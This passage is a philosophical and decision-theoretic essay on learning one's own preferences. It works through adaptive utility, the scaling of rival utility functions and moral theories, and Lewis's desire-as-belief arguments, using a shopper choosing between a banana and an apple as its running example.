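So far, the shopper's likelihoods of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have had no stated source. If "she likes bananas" meant only that this bite is pleasant, the likelihoods would be 1 or 0 and a single bite would settle the question. A likelihood of 0.3 for an unripe banana makes sense only if liking is a lasting disposition that shows in good conditions but often doesn't in bad ones. To use a bite as evidence, she needs some idea of how often people who like bananas enjoy an unripe one, and she has to get that from other fruit or other people. Houlding gives a similar case in which the agent cannot tell whether the banana she ate was ripe. He points out that with such noisy observations she will never be certain of her preferences.

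Theories of learning by experience differ over how much one bite reveals. Cooke's agent learns the exact utility of whatever she consumes. In *Learning the Krepsian State*, Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016) assume that she learns only her relative preference between the outcomes she has consumed, so she has to try two things to learn anything. According to Houlding, Cyert and DeGroot suggested that she may notice only whether something was better or worse than she had expected. Suppose the shopper notices this without error. She expected 4, so a banana better than that can only be ripe and to her liking, and her estimate rises to 10. If it is no better than expected, the other three hypotheses get 1/3 each and her estimate falls to 2. The expected value of her new estimate is still 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. But to learn this way, she has to remember what she expected and compare it honestly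 with what she felt.

She also has to know what caused the feeling. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose true tastes are fixed but unknown. Her experienced utility from a meal is a baseline, plus the value to her of each good in it, plus a random error. She estimates the values of the goods from all her past meals by least squares. In the main model she knows the baseline. If she didn't, she might attribute the effect of a bad day to the banana. Her past meals must also have varied enough to separate the goods. If she has always eaten bananas and yoghurt together, she can estimate their combined value but not how much each contributes, because any split fits her experience equally well.

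Eating more meals does not always correct her mistakes. Suppose she overrates bananas by 2 and underrates yoghurt by 2. On average, a bowl with both is as good as she expected, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. Della Lena and colleagues show that a seller who knew her errors could choose such combinations to stop her from learning, while a seller who wanted her to learn would do best to offer one good at a time.

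Learning from testimony requires a different assumption, that other people's reports are connected with the shopper's tastes. Suppose a friend would recommend bananas with probability 0.8 if she would like them and 0.2 if she would not. If he recommends them, the probability that she likes bananas rises to 0.8, while the probability of ripeness stays at 1/2. The banana is worth 7 on average if she likes bananas and 1 if she does not, so her estimate becomes 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, which is enough for her to buy it. An advertisement that she would have seen whether or not she likes bananas is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it should not change her probabilities.

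Statistics about other people are a form of testimony too. Houlding describes work by Chajewska and colleagues on a medical analyst who must find out what a patient wants from a prenatal test and starts from a prior based on similar patients. This prior is reasonable if the patient resembles the group in the ways that matter. The shopper could avoid relying on others by imagining the taste, but people are not very good at this. *Preference Discovery* cites a 2005 review by Wilson and Gilbert that found extensive evidence of systematic errors in forecasting happiness.

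The shopper's own past choices are often no evidence about what she likes. She has bought apples for years because her estimate for a banana was lower, and that estimate would have been the same whether or not she in fact likes bananas. Her record is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds between them do not change. A past choice is evidence about θ only if something that depends on θ influenced it. If someone has forgotten a holiday but finds receipts for one mango on the first day and six on the second, she has some reason to think she likes mangoes, because she probably bought the six after eating the one.

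In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), an observer tries to learn someone's utility function from her choices, starting with a prior over possible utility functions. The method assumes that the choices satisfy certain criteria of rationality. Even if they do, the observer can never fully recover the utility function, because preferences alone do not identify it.

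Experience, testimony and past choices can all help the shopper find out how much she would enjoy a banana. She may also be unsure how much enjoyment should matter relative to health. A pleasant taste is equally likely under "enjoyment matters more" and "health matters more", so observing one doesn't change the odds between them. To use Bayes' rule on that question, she first has to say what she would be more likely to observe if one of them were true, and it is not obvious what that would be.

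### What a single choice can show

Suppose a second shopper knows her tastes perfectly. A ripe banana is worth 6 to her and an unripe one 2, which are the averages of the first shopper's candidates. She also gives ripeness a probability of 1/2, so the banana is worth 4 to her and she buys the apple. If each shopper makes just one choice, before tasting anything, they will choose alike at every price and in every gamble on the banana's ripeness, because adaptive utility is a utility function with the expected-utility form. Houlding accepts this and says adaptive utility is of little benefit in a one-off decision.

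For the same reason, Houlding rejects one of Cyert and DeGroot's motives for the theory, which was that learning about one's preferences could explain the Allais paradox, in which people's choices fit no single utility function. In the version he uses, most people prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u(£3,000) > 0.8 · u(£4,000). The second requires 0.2 · u(£4,000) > 0.25 · u(£3,000), which is the same as 0.8 · u(£4,000) > u(£3,000). No utility function, or average of utility functions, satisfies both. Adaptive utility could explain the pattern only if people learned something about their tastes between the two questions, and being offered a pair of lotteries seems unlikely to teach them about their tastes.

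The two shoppers begin to differ when they choose more than once. Suppose both can see that all the bananas are ripe. On Monday each buys a banana, because 6 is more than 5, and each finds it unpleasant. For the first shopper, the probability that she likes bananas falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11, and the value of a ripe banana falls to 2.89, so on Tuesday she buys an apple. The second shopper had nothing to learn about her tastes, so she attributes the unpleasant taste to chance and buys another banana. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, therefore present the theory as one for decisions over several periods, in which people try different goods or brands partly to find out what they prefer.

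Someone watching the shop, however, could not be sure that the first shopper had learned anything. She might have known her tastes all along and simply wanted a change. *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on taste in music that faced the same problem. Subjects chose repeatedly between musical styles that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and the researchers observed how satisfied they were after each choice. The fitted models allow for satiation as well as Bayesian learning. Subjects explored more at the beginning when the styles were unfamiliar, as expected if they were learning, but both groups kept exploring to the end. In the best-fitting model some of the exploration is random, so a switch is not always a sign that a subject had learned something.

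Cooke looks for better evidence in choices about future options. In his example, a commuter named Alice knows buses well but has never used Uber, and she thinks she will probably like the bus better. She expects to start walking to a new job tomorrow, so she takes the bus today. During the day she learns that she will stay in her current job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. An observer who saw only one of the trips would conclude that she prefers whichever she took, so the two trips would lead to conflicting conclusions. Her beliefs about her tastes have not changed, but trying Uber has become useful because she will face the same choice again.

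Alice may also care about keeping her options open. If she takes the bus today, she loses nothing by buying a monthly pass that commits her to the bus tomorrow, but if she tries Uber today, she may refuse the pass in case she likes Uber. Boredom with buses would not explain this, because someone who knew her tastes, including how soon she gets bored, could predict which she would want tomorrow. But a first ride would also teach her how punctual the drivers are, which is a fact about the service, not about her. Houlding makes a similar complaint about two studies of how people choose detergents and anti-ulcer drugs, where utility is uncertain only because the buyer does not know the product's attributes.

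Cyert and DeGroot claimed that if an agent will learn about her tastes whatever she chooses, the prospect of this information can change her best first choice. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, since her present estimate already equals the average of her later ones. He is right if today's lunch and tomorrow's are separate purchases. A free taste of banana that the shopper will get this evening anyway gives her no reason to buy one at noon. But suppose the shop offers her a small discount if she also pays today for tomorrow's apple. She should accept if she has no taste to come, but if she will taste a banana this evening, she may do better to refuse, because after a pleasant taste she would want a banana tomorrow instead. Cyert and DeGroot's claim therefore holds when the first choice limits the later ones.

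## Putting rival objectives on one scale

So far the shopper has averaged her utilities under "likes bananas" and "dislikes bananas" as if both were in the same unit. But her preferences don't establish a common unit. The unit under each candidate objective is arbitrary, and changing one of them can shift the average enough to reverse her choice.

Houlding shows that rescaling one candidate utility function can change which decision an agent should make. Suppose she must choose between d₁ and d₂, and two candidates each have probability 1/2. Under the first candidate, d₁ is worth 2 and d₂ is worth 4. Under the second, d₁ is worth 1 and d₂ is worth 0. The averages are 1.5 and 2, so she should choose d₂. Multiplying the second candidate's utilities by 3 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the averages become 2.5 and 2, so she should choose d₁.

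The same thing happens with the banana. After the pleasant taste its expected utility was 7.07, against 5 for the apple. Now multiply all the utilities under "dislikes" by k, including the apple's:

EU(banana) = 0.600 × 10 + 0.200 × 4 + k · (0.133 × 2 + 0.067 × 0) = 6.8 + 0.267k

EU(apple) = 0.8 × 5 + k · 0.2 × 5 = 4 + k

The apple is better once k exceeds 2.8/0.733, or about 3.82. Before the taste, the threshold was 0.5, and if k was below that, she should have bought the banana without trying it. A second pleasant taste, independent of the first under each hypothesis, would raise the threshold to about 23.3. Strong evidence about her taste can therefore make up for a badly chosen unit.

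She can compare the fruits without matching the zeros of the scales, as long as the units are comparable. Adding a constant d to every utility under "dislikes" raises the expected utility of both fruits by 0.2d, so her choice doesn't change.

In general, suppose that we multiply the utilities under each candidate θᵢ by a factor cᵢ. The value of an act a is then

P(θ₁) · c₁ · u(a|θ₁) + … + P(θₙ) · cₙ · u(a|θₙ)

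and the probabilities and factors enter only as products. In Houlding's example, tripling the second candidate's utilities at equal priors leads to the same choices as keeping the original units and giving the candidates probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. So an instruction to hold equal priors over objectives has no fixed meaning for choice until someone supplies a common scale. Bayes' rule does not supply one, because evidence multiplies each product by a likelihood, however the product divides into probability and unit. The agent can ignore the problem only when one option is best under every candidate.

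### Shared best and worst outcomes

Boutilier's solution, as Houlding describes it, is to assume that the same outcome r* is best under every candidate and the same outcome r₀ is worst. He calls this extremum equivalence. Each candidate then gets the value 1 at r* and 0 at r₀:

v(r|θ) = [u(r|θ) − u(r₀|θ)] / [u(r*|θ) − u(r₀|θ)]

Houlding applies the method to an agent who is unsure how averse she is to risk. Her rewards run from 0 to 100, and her utility is log(r + θ), normalised, where θ is 10, 20 or 30. A reward of 50 then has a utility of about 0.747, 0.699 or 0.669 respectively. With equal priors the average is 0.705, so she should prefer a certain 50 to a 70 per cent chance of 100, but not to a 71 per cent chance.

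The shopper's three outcomes do not meet the assumption, because a ripe banana is the best if she likes bananas and the apple is the best if she does not. But she can add outcomes that have nothing to do with bananas, such as her favourite meal and going hungry. A k of 4 would then mean that the difference between her favourite meal and hunger is four times as large if she dislikes bananas, which is hard to believe. For plain questions of taste, this is a good reason to treat her original numbers as comparable.

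It is a good reason only because the meal and the hunger plausibly matter equally under both candidates, which extremum equivalence alone does not ensure. Suppose someone is unsure whether she cares a lot about money or hardly at all. Having £100 is better than having nothing under both candidates, so the formula gives the £100 a value of 1 under both, and the candidate on which money hardly matters influences her gambles as much as the one on which it matters a lot. Similarly, a long, healthy and pleasant life may be best under both "enjoyment matters more" and "health matters more", but it need not be equally good under both.

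### Gambles over tastes

Houlding thinks extremum equivalence is unreasonable for many problems, partly because a candidate may reverse the agent's preferences. He asks her instead to compare pairs, each made up of a reward and a state of mind. She gives the best pair the value 1 and the worst pair the value 0. For each candidate θ, she then takes the best reward under θ and finds the probability q₁ at which she is indifferent between having that reward with θ true and a gamble that yields the best pair with probability q₁ and the worst pair otherwise. She finds q₀ in the same way for the worst reward under θ. The scaled utility is

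v(r|θ) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) · [u(r|θ) − min u] / [max u − min u]

where the maximum and minimum are over rewards under θ.

His example is a patient choosing a treatment. Each result has a score s for side effects and a score t for speed of recovery, both from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. Under θ₁ only speed matters, and u = t. Under θ₂ speed is only fairly important, and u = 0.5s + 0.5t. The patient's best pair is a perfect result with θ₁ true, and her worst is the worst result with θ₁ true. Under θ₂ she puts the perfect result at 0.7 and the worst at 0.2, so the scaled utility is 0.2 + 0.5 · (0.5s + 0.5t). (Houlding prints a slope of 0.4 and a constant of 0.3, which do not fit his own two conditions.)

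Suppose that treatment A has t = 0.8 and s = 0.1, that treatment B has t = 0.6 and s = 0.9, and that the two candidate objectives are equally likely. On the original scales, A averages 0.625 and B averages 0.675. On the new scales, A averages 0.6125 and B averages 0.5875, so she should switch to A.

The method assumes that the patient can compare how good a quick recovery would be if speed were all that mattered to her with how good it would be if it were not. Nobody could run these gambles or the ones in Houlding's proof. He also concedes that if she could rank every pair this way, adaptive utility would lose much of its point, because she would already know her preferences. His procedure requires only two comparisons for each candidate, but the choice can depend heavily on them. If she admires people with balanced priorities, she may put the perfect result under θ₂ at 0.9 instead of 0.7.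 The averages are then 0.6575 for A and 0.6625 for B, so her wish to be a certain sort of person changes her choice back to B.

### Giving each candidate an equal say

The same problem arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. Many moral philosophers think she should maximise expected choice-worthiness, where an option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. This sum has the same form as adaptive utility, with theories in place of tastes, and it needs a common unit. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the mean. If we set their units so that they agree about a world with one inhabitant, then raising everyone's wellbeing by one unit in a world of eight billion is worth eight billion on the total view and 1 on the average view. Even a small credence in the total view would then settle almost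 every question about population. If we instead make them agree about a world vastly larger than ours, the average view dominates.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a scale in the spread of each theory's values. Their guiding idea is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. The oldest proposal of this kind, which Ted Lockhart made for moral theories, equalises the range:

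v(o) = [u(o) − min u] / [max u − min u]

The formula is the same as Boutilier's, except that the best and worst options can differ between theories. It gives the wrong answer when one theory sorts options into two groups and another spreads them out. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On the absolutist theory, lying is in the lower of two groups, so it lowers the score by the whole range, which is 1. If saving her family counts as four lives on a utilitarian range of twenty billion, it is worth 0.0000000002. The formula therefore implies that she should tell the truth, even if her credence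 in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance:

v(o) = [u(o) − mean u] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Take two theories that both run from 0 to 1 over a hundred options. The first puts half the options at 0 and half at 1, so σ is 0.5. The second puts one option at 0, one at 1 and the rest at 0.5, so σ is about 0.07. After division by σ, the first theory has a range of 2 and the second a range of about 14. This goes some way towards correcting the imbalance in Sophie's case.

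Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each mentioned another measure of spread to show that equalising the range is arbitrary. Sepielli's was the gap between the mean and the maximum. Suppose one theory gives nine options a value of 1 and a tenth a value of 0, and a second theory reverses these values. The gap is 0.1 for the first theory and 0.9 for the second, so equalising it gives the first nine times the weight of the second. The two theories have the same variance, so equalising variance gives them equal weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also derive this method from two formal versions of equal influence, though they call their conclusion tentative.

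Sometimes the agent should not want the candidates to have equal influence. Suppose the shopper gives probability 0.6 to a candidate on which an apple is worth 5 and a banana 4.9, and 0.4 to one on which an apple is worth 2 and a banana 10. If these numbers are already comparable, the banana's expected advantage is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 3.14. Normalising over the two fruits, by range or by variance, makes the gap between them the same size under both candidates, so she buys the apple, which the more probable candidate favours. If she were exactly indifferent under the first candidate, the method would leave its utilities unchanged and she would buy the banana. Any preference under that candidate, however slight, therefore gives it full weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a similar objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and they disagree among themselves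 about whether equal influence is relevant to how theories really compare.

They distinguish narrow methods, which set the scale afresh for each decision, from broad ones, which set it once across all the decisions the agent might face. They show that every narrow method can lead to cycles, so they would not normalise over just two fruits. With only two options, a narrow method makes the gap between them the same size for every candidate objective, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the candidates with more total probability. Suppose that three candidates are equally likely. From best to worst, the first ranks apple, banana, cherry, the second banana, cherry, apple, and the third cherry, apple, banana. The shopper then chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, each time by two candidates to one.

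A broad method avoids this and lets some decisions matter more under one candidate than under another, but it needs a weight for every option the agent might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the weights from her fundamental prior, the probabilities she would have before any evidence, because weights based on current beliefs would change the scale whenever she learned something. They admit that the broad version is much harder to use, but say it is meant as a standard of correct choice, not necessarily as a practical guide. The weights are themselves a prior, and someone has to decide how to divide up the set it covers. In the example with a hundred options, if the agent gave the 98 middling options almost no weight and the two extremes equal weight, σ would be close to 0.5 for both theories, and the variance method would treat them as the range method does.

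### Choosing without a common scale

The shopper could instead act on the single most probable candidate, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a rule of this kind for moral theories. The rule requires no comparison of units, but it ignores how much is at stake. If one candidate has probability 0.51 and slightly favours a gamble that would be a disaster under the other, she takes the gamble. Her choice also depends on how she divides the set. If "dislikes bananas" has probability 0.4 and "likes bananas" 0.6, she buys the banana. If she splits "likes bananas" into "likes them a little" and "likes them a lot", at 0.3 each, "dislikes bananas" becomes the most probable candidate and she buys the apple.

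A vote takes account of all the candidates. MacAskill proposed a form of the Borda count for theories that only rank options or that we cannot compare. An option gets one point from a candidate for every option it beats under that candidate, multiplied by the candidate's probability. Suppose the shop has apples, bananas and plantains. A candidate with probability 0.6 ranks them in that order, and one with probability 0.4 ranks bananas first, plantains second and apples last. Apples score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and bananas score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so bananas win. If the shop runs out of plantains, which neither candidate ranks first, apples win by 0.6 to 0.4.

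Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count seems to turn mere rankings into quantities without saying so. He is right, because the points are a utility function in which every step down the ranking has the same size, which gives the vote a common scale. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord keep the analogy with voting. For theories that measure the gaps between options in units we cannot compare, their chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* rejects both the Borda count and Lockhart's principle in favour of equal variance.

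That does not solve the problem with the plantains. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and does not simply obey one candidate can be affected by irrelevant alternatives. Any such method is also vulnerable to lying, which matters more when the candidates belong to different people who report their own utilities.

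### Whether choices reveal the scale

A result about state-dependent utility, where the worth of a prize depends on which state of the world is true, makes it doubtful that an observer could work out the shopper's units from her behaviour. Suppose a woman is indifferent between receiving £10 if she falls ill next year and £10 if she stays well. She may think that illness has probability 1/2 and that money is worth the same to her either way, or that illness has probability 1/4 and that money would be worth three times as much to her if she were ill. Her choices between small bets fit both descriptions.

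Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general formula. Let π(s) be the probability of state s, let u be a utility function that does not depend on the state, and pick any positive number γ(s) for each state. With finitely many states, define

π̂(s) = π(s) · γ(s) / E(γ) and û(c, s) = u(c) / γ(s)

where E(γ) is the average of γ weighted by π. In the product π̂(s) · û(c, s) the γ(s) cancels, which leaves π(s) · u(c) / E(γ). The expected utility of every act is therefore divided by the same constant, and the ranking of acts does not change. Savage's theory yields a single probability function only because it adds a convention that the same consequence has the same utility in every state. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had likewise pointed out that the probability is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome.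 Karni complains that no choice could refute the convention, and that imposing such restrictions for the sake of mathematical elegance is "not good scholarship".

Houlding notes that adaptive utility in a one-off decision is a special type of state-dependent utility, with θ as part of the state. If γ depends only on θ, then 1/γ changes the unit under each candidate and π̂ changes the candidate's probability to compensate. An observer who finds that two candidates have equal influence on the shopper's choices can't tell whether the shopper has equal priors and a common unit, or priors of 1/4 and 3/4 and units in the ratio 3 to 1. Watching her respond to evidence doesn't help if the likelihoods are the same in both descriptions, because the posteriors then differ by the same factors as the priors.

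Karni responds by observing a richer set of choices. His agent chooses a plan in advance, specifying what action to take and what bet to hold for each piece of information she might receive. For example, she might decide which diet and exercise regime to follow, and which health and life insurance to buy, for each possible result of a cholesterol test. Her actions can change the probability of a heart attack, and the insurance pays according to whether she has one.

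Karni looks for bets whose payments exactly offset the effect of each outcome on the agent's wellbeing, which he calls constant utility bets. An agent who holds one has no stake in which outcome occurs. She still cares how unpleasant the exercise is, but a worrying test result gives her no reason to put up with more of it. If it does make her exercise more, the insurance was not a constant utility bet. Her plans can therefore reveal which bets have constant utility, whereas Savage had to stipulate it. Together with Karni's other axioms, this fixes a unique set of probabilities for outcomes and observations, given each action. He argues that when a client's own conduct affects the risk, an insurer who wrongly separates her beliefs from her utilities may mispredict how she will respond to new information, and may sell her a policy that she accepts but that gives her the wrong incentives.

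The reply works less well when the unknown is the agent's own objective. Karni's bets pay out on events that both sides can observe and that his agent can make more or less likely, whereas Houlding's shopper can't influence which taste she has. After she has eaten enough bananas, she and a bookmaker might agree on whether she likes them, so a rough bet on her taste is imaginable. But no event would settle a bet on whether enjoyment ought to count for more than health, so she has to supply the scale for that comparison herself.

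## Whether a belief about value can take the place of a desire

David Hume would have denied that wanting a banana is just believing that a banana would be good, though it may seem so once the shopper's objective is a hypothesis. He called reason the slave of the passions. In *Desire as belief II* (first published in 1996), Lewis (1999) takes this to mean that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs.

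*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends Hume against an opponent who offers a counterexample. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. The opponent concludes that a belief has moved you against your desire. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate, and that this desire moves you even though it is "cold" and you feel no enthusiasm for it. The opponent can still ask whether such a cold desire is anything more than the belief that something would be good. Lewis states one precise version of that suggestion and tries to prove it false.

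### Desirability as a probability

Lewis used the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Jeffrey assigns a desirability, V, to every proposition, including those that the agent cannot make true. If S₁, …, Sₙ is a complete set, then

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · V(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) · V(A and Sₙ)

Savage suggested reading V(A) as news value, which is how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. Suppose a friend is bringing the shopper's lunch, and let A be the proposition that the lunch is a banana. If a ripe banana is worth 6 to her, an unripe one is worth 2, and she thinks any banana he brings is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, then V(A) is 4.

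Now let A° be the proposition that A would be good, and let desirability run from 0 to 1. Lewis's desire-as-belief thesis is that for every proposition A there is a proposition A° such that, for every rational agent,

V(A) = P(A°)

The thesis leaves open what goodness is. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that A° could mean that A is objectively good or only that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires.

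### Lewis's proof

The simpler of Lewis's proofs, from 1996, has one further premise, Invariance, which is that learning A does not change how desirable A is. Let V_A and P_A be the agent's desirabilities and probabilities after she learns A. The thesis must hold both before and after, so

P(A°) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(A°) = P(A° | A)

The first and third equalities follow from the thesis, the second from Invariance, and the last from conditionalising. Together they imply that A° is independent of A. But even if A° and A are independent in an agent's initial beliefs, they can easily stop being independent when she learns something else.

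Suppose the shopper gives A and A° a probability of 1/2 each and thinks they are independent. Her friend, who knows whether each is true, tells her only that at least one of them is. She rules out the case in which both are false and divides her probability equally among the other three. If he had told her instead that they were not both true, she would have ruled out the case in which both are true.

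| | Before | After "A or A°" | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A° | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A but not A° | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A° but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| P(A°) given A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

After she learns "A or A°", the thesis requires the banana's desirability to be 2/3, and then 1/2 once she learns that she is getting it. Invariance rules out this change. The result does not depend on these numbers. Learning "A or A°" divides P(A°) by P(A or A°), which is less than 1, but it does not change P(A° | A), because A already implies "A or A°".

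Requiring only that desirability be close to P(A°) does not help. If A and A° each start at 0.1, learning "A or A°" raises P(A°) to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, while P(A° | A) stays at 0.1. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that such gaps can occur in either direction, so requiring desirability to be proportional to P(A°) fails too.

### What the proof rules out

Lewis argued against an identity that is supposed to hold for every credence function, with the same proposition A° throughout. If Invariance is true, his proof refutes that identity except in trivial cases, such as an agent who is already certain whether A is true. Beliefs about value could still produce desires, and an agent's desirabilities can sometimes equal her probabilities of goodness, as the shopper's did before her friend spoke.

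However, even a single agent who satisfies the equation for every proposition must have odd beliefs. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz imagines Frederic, who ultimately wants only that everything that ought to be true is true. Frederic gives a possible world the value 1 if it is as it ought to be by its own norms, and 0 otherwise. Suppose he considers four worlds equally likely, and two of them have the value 1. Let B be the proposition that a particular one of those two is actual. The desirability of B is 1, so he must be certain that B ought to be true. The desirability of "not B" is 1/3, because one of the three remaining worlds has the value 1, so he must also give probability 1/3 to "not B ought to be true". He therefore gives probability 1/3 to a moral dilemma in which B and its negation are both obligatory. Schwarz shows that giving forbidden worlds a value of −1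 does not remove the problem.

Averaging over levels of goodness is a different claim. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree gᵢ, then

V(A) = g₁ · P(G₁ | A) + … + gₙ · P(Gₙ | A)

Bradley and Stefánsson show that this follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort the possible worlds by how good they are. No single proposition needs to have a probability equal to V(A). For example, before the shopper tasted the banana, she valued it at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. No combination of her four equally likely hypotheses has a probability of 0.4, because the probability of every combination is a multiple of 0.25.

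Adaptive utility needs a further defence, because it weights the candidate objectives by P(θ) rather than P(θ | A), and Lewis also argued against a thesis that has many levels of goodness and uses unconditional weights. But adaptive utility is a rule for choosing, and such a rule need not satisfy Invariance. If the shopper picks her own lunch, her choice does not affect her taste, so P(θ) is the right weight. Her choice may still be evidence about her taste, so learning what she picked may change the value of the banana.

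Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that Broome's proposal is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Since the proposal follows from Jeffrey's formula, anyone who accepts the formula has to give up at least one of the three conditions.

### Conditional goodness

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaces the probability of A° with its probability given A:

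V(A) = P(A° | A)

This version still holds after the friend's remark, "A or A°", because the remark leaves P(A° | A) at 1/2. It also gives the right answer in a case where the original thesis does not. Suppose the friend knows the shopper's tastes, and brings a banana with probability 0.8 if it would be good and 0.2 if it would not. If she thinks a banana is equally likely to be good or not, P(A°) is 0.5 but P(A° | A) is 0.8. She should welcome the news that he has brought a banana to degree 0.8, because he probably had a good reason. If she has to choose the lunch herself, she should use 0.5, because her choice does not draw on his knowledge.

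Lewis accepted that a theory of this kind is anti-Humean, but he did not think it was the right kind of anti-Humeanism. On his reading, it adds one desire that every rational agent must have, for the world to be good, and beliefs then guide that desire in the ordinary way. This seems a fair description of Price's equation, but an anti-Humean may be content with it, since no rational agent could then believe something good and be indifferent to it.

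Any version with only two levels, good and not good, faces a counterexample from Bradley and Stefánsson. Your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. According to the original thesis, saving both is then only about 5 per cent more desirable than saving Ann alone. Most people would consider it about twice as desirable, in the sense that saving Ann for certain is as good as an even chance of saving both or neither. The thesis can allow for that only if you are no more than 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit for each falls to 1/6. Conditioning on Ann's being saved does not help, because it leaves you just as sure that saving her would be good. The example also counts against simple versions based on causal decision theory,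 which Graham Oddie and others have proposed to get round Lewis's proof. It does not count against Broome's average, which can give one rescue a moderate value and two rescues a higher one.

### Giving up Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's proof because they reject Invariance. A tautology is no news, so Jeffrey gives it a constant desirability, usually 0. For any proposition B, it follows that

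P(B) · V(B) + P(not B) · V(not B) = 0

Suppose a banana lunch is 4 units better than the alternative. If the shopper gives it a probability of 1/2, its desirability is 2 and the alternative's is −2. At a probability of 0.9, the two desirabilities are 0.4 and −3.6. Once she is certain of the banana, its desirability is 0, because it is no longer news.

This describes news value well, but the gap stayed at 4 and only the zero from which she measured changed. If we keep the utility of each fully described outcome fixed, as adaptive utility does under each candidate, Invariance follows from Jeffrey's formula, because learning A does not change the probabilities given A. According to Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey and James Joyce both accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. Rejecting Invariance therefore does little to help someone compare desirabilities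 on one scale before and after learning.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, offer a way to keep both Invariance and a restricted form of the thesis. They describe each possible world by a pair of states, one for all the non-evaluative facts and one for all the facts about value. If the agent's probability for each pair is the product of her probabilities for its two members, then "bananas are good" is independent of whether she gets one, and stays independent when she learns more non-evaluative facts. The friend's remark broke the independence only because "A or A°" mixes the two kinds of fact.

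The construction is consistent, but it prevents any non-evaluative observation from changing the agent's beliefs about value. A shopper with such probabilities could eat bananas for a year without learning anything about whether they are good. An agent who learns her objective from experience needs the correlations that Bradley and List exclude. They allow for agents with such correlations, but think these agents should give up Invariance. In their example, a good high-jumper who is a poor sprinter prefers a standard of athleticism that favours high-jumpers, and may change his preference if he learns that he will sprint well. But preferring that a standard be correct gives him no reason to believe that it is.

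### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but drop the requirement that A° stay the same. If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", its content depends on who says it and when. After the friend's remark, the shopper can express her desire with a new proposition with probability 1/2, instead of the old one, whose probability has risen to 2/3. Lewis had considered this reply and called it "too easy", because an agent with enough different degrees of belief can always find some proposition with the right probability.

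Hájek and Pettit answer that in several established ethical theories, the meaning of evaluative words does depend on the agent. G. E. Moore described a view on which calling something good reports the speaker's approval. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities. Both theories explain why a change in the agent's attitudes can change what her sentence means.

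A familiar objection to reading value claims as reports of the speaker's attitudes is that if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we have not disagreed. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they are alike will treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, so they still have something to discuss. But this reading is a poor fit for learning about an objective. Bayes' rule relates the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence to the probability of the same hypothesis after it. If tasting a banana changes what "bananas are good" means, a shopper's prior and posterior are about different hypotheses, and she has not found out whether the first is true.

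### What would make a hypothesis about value true

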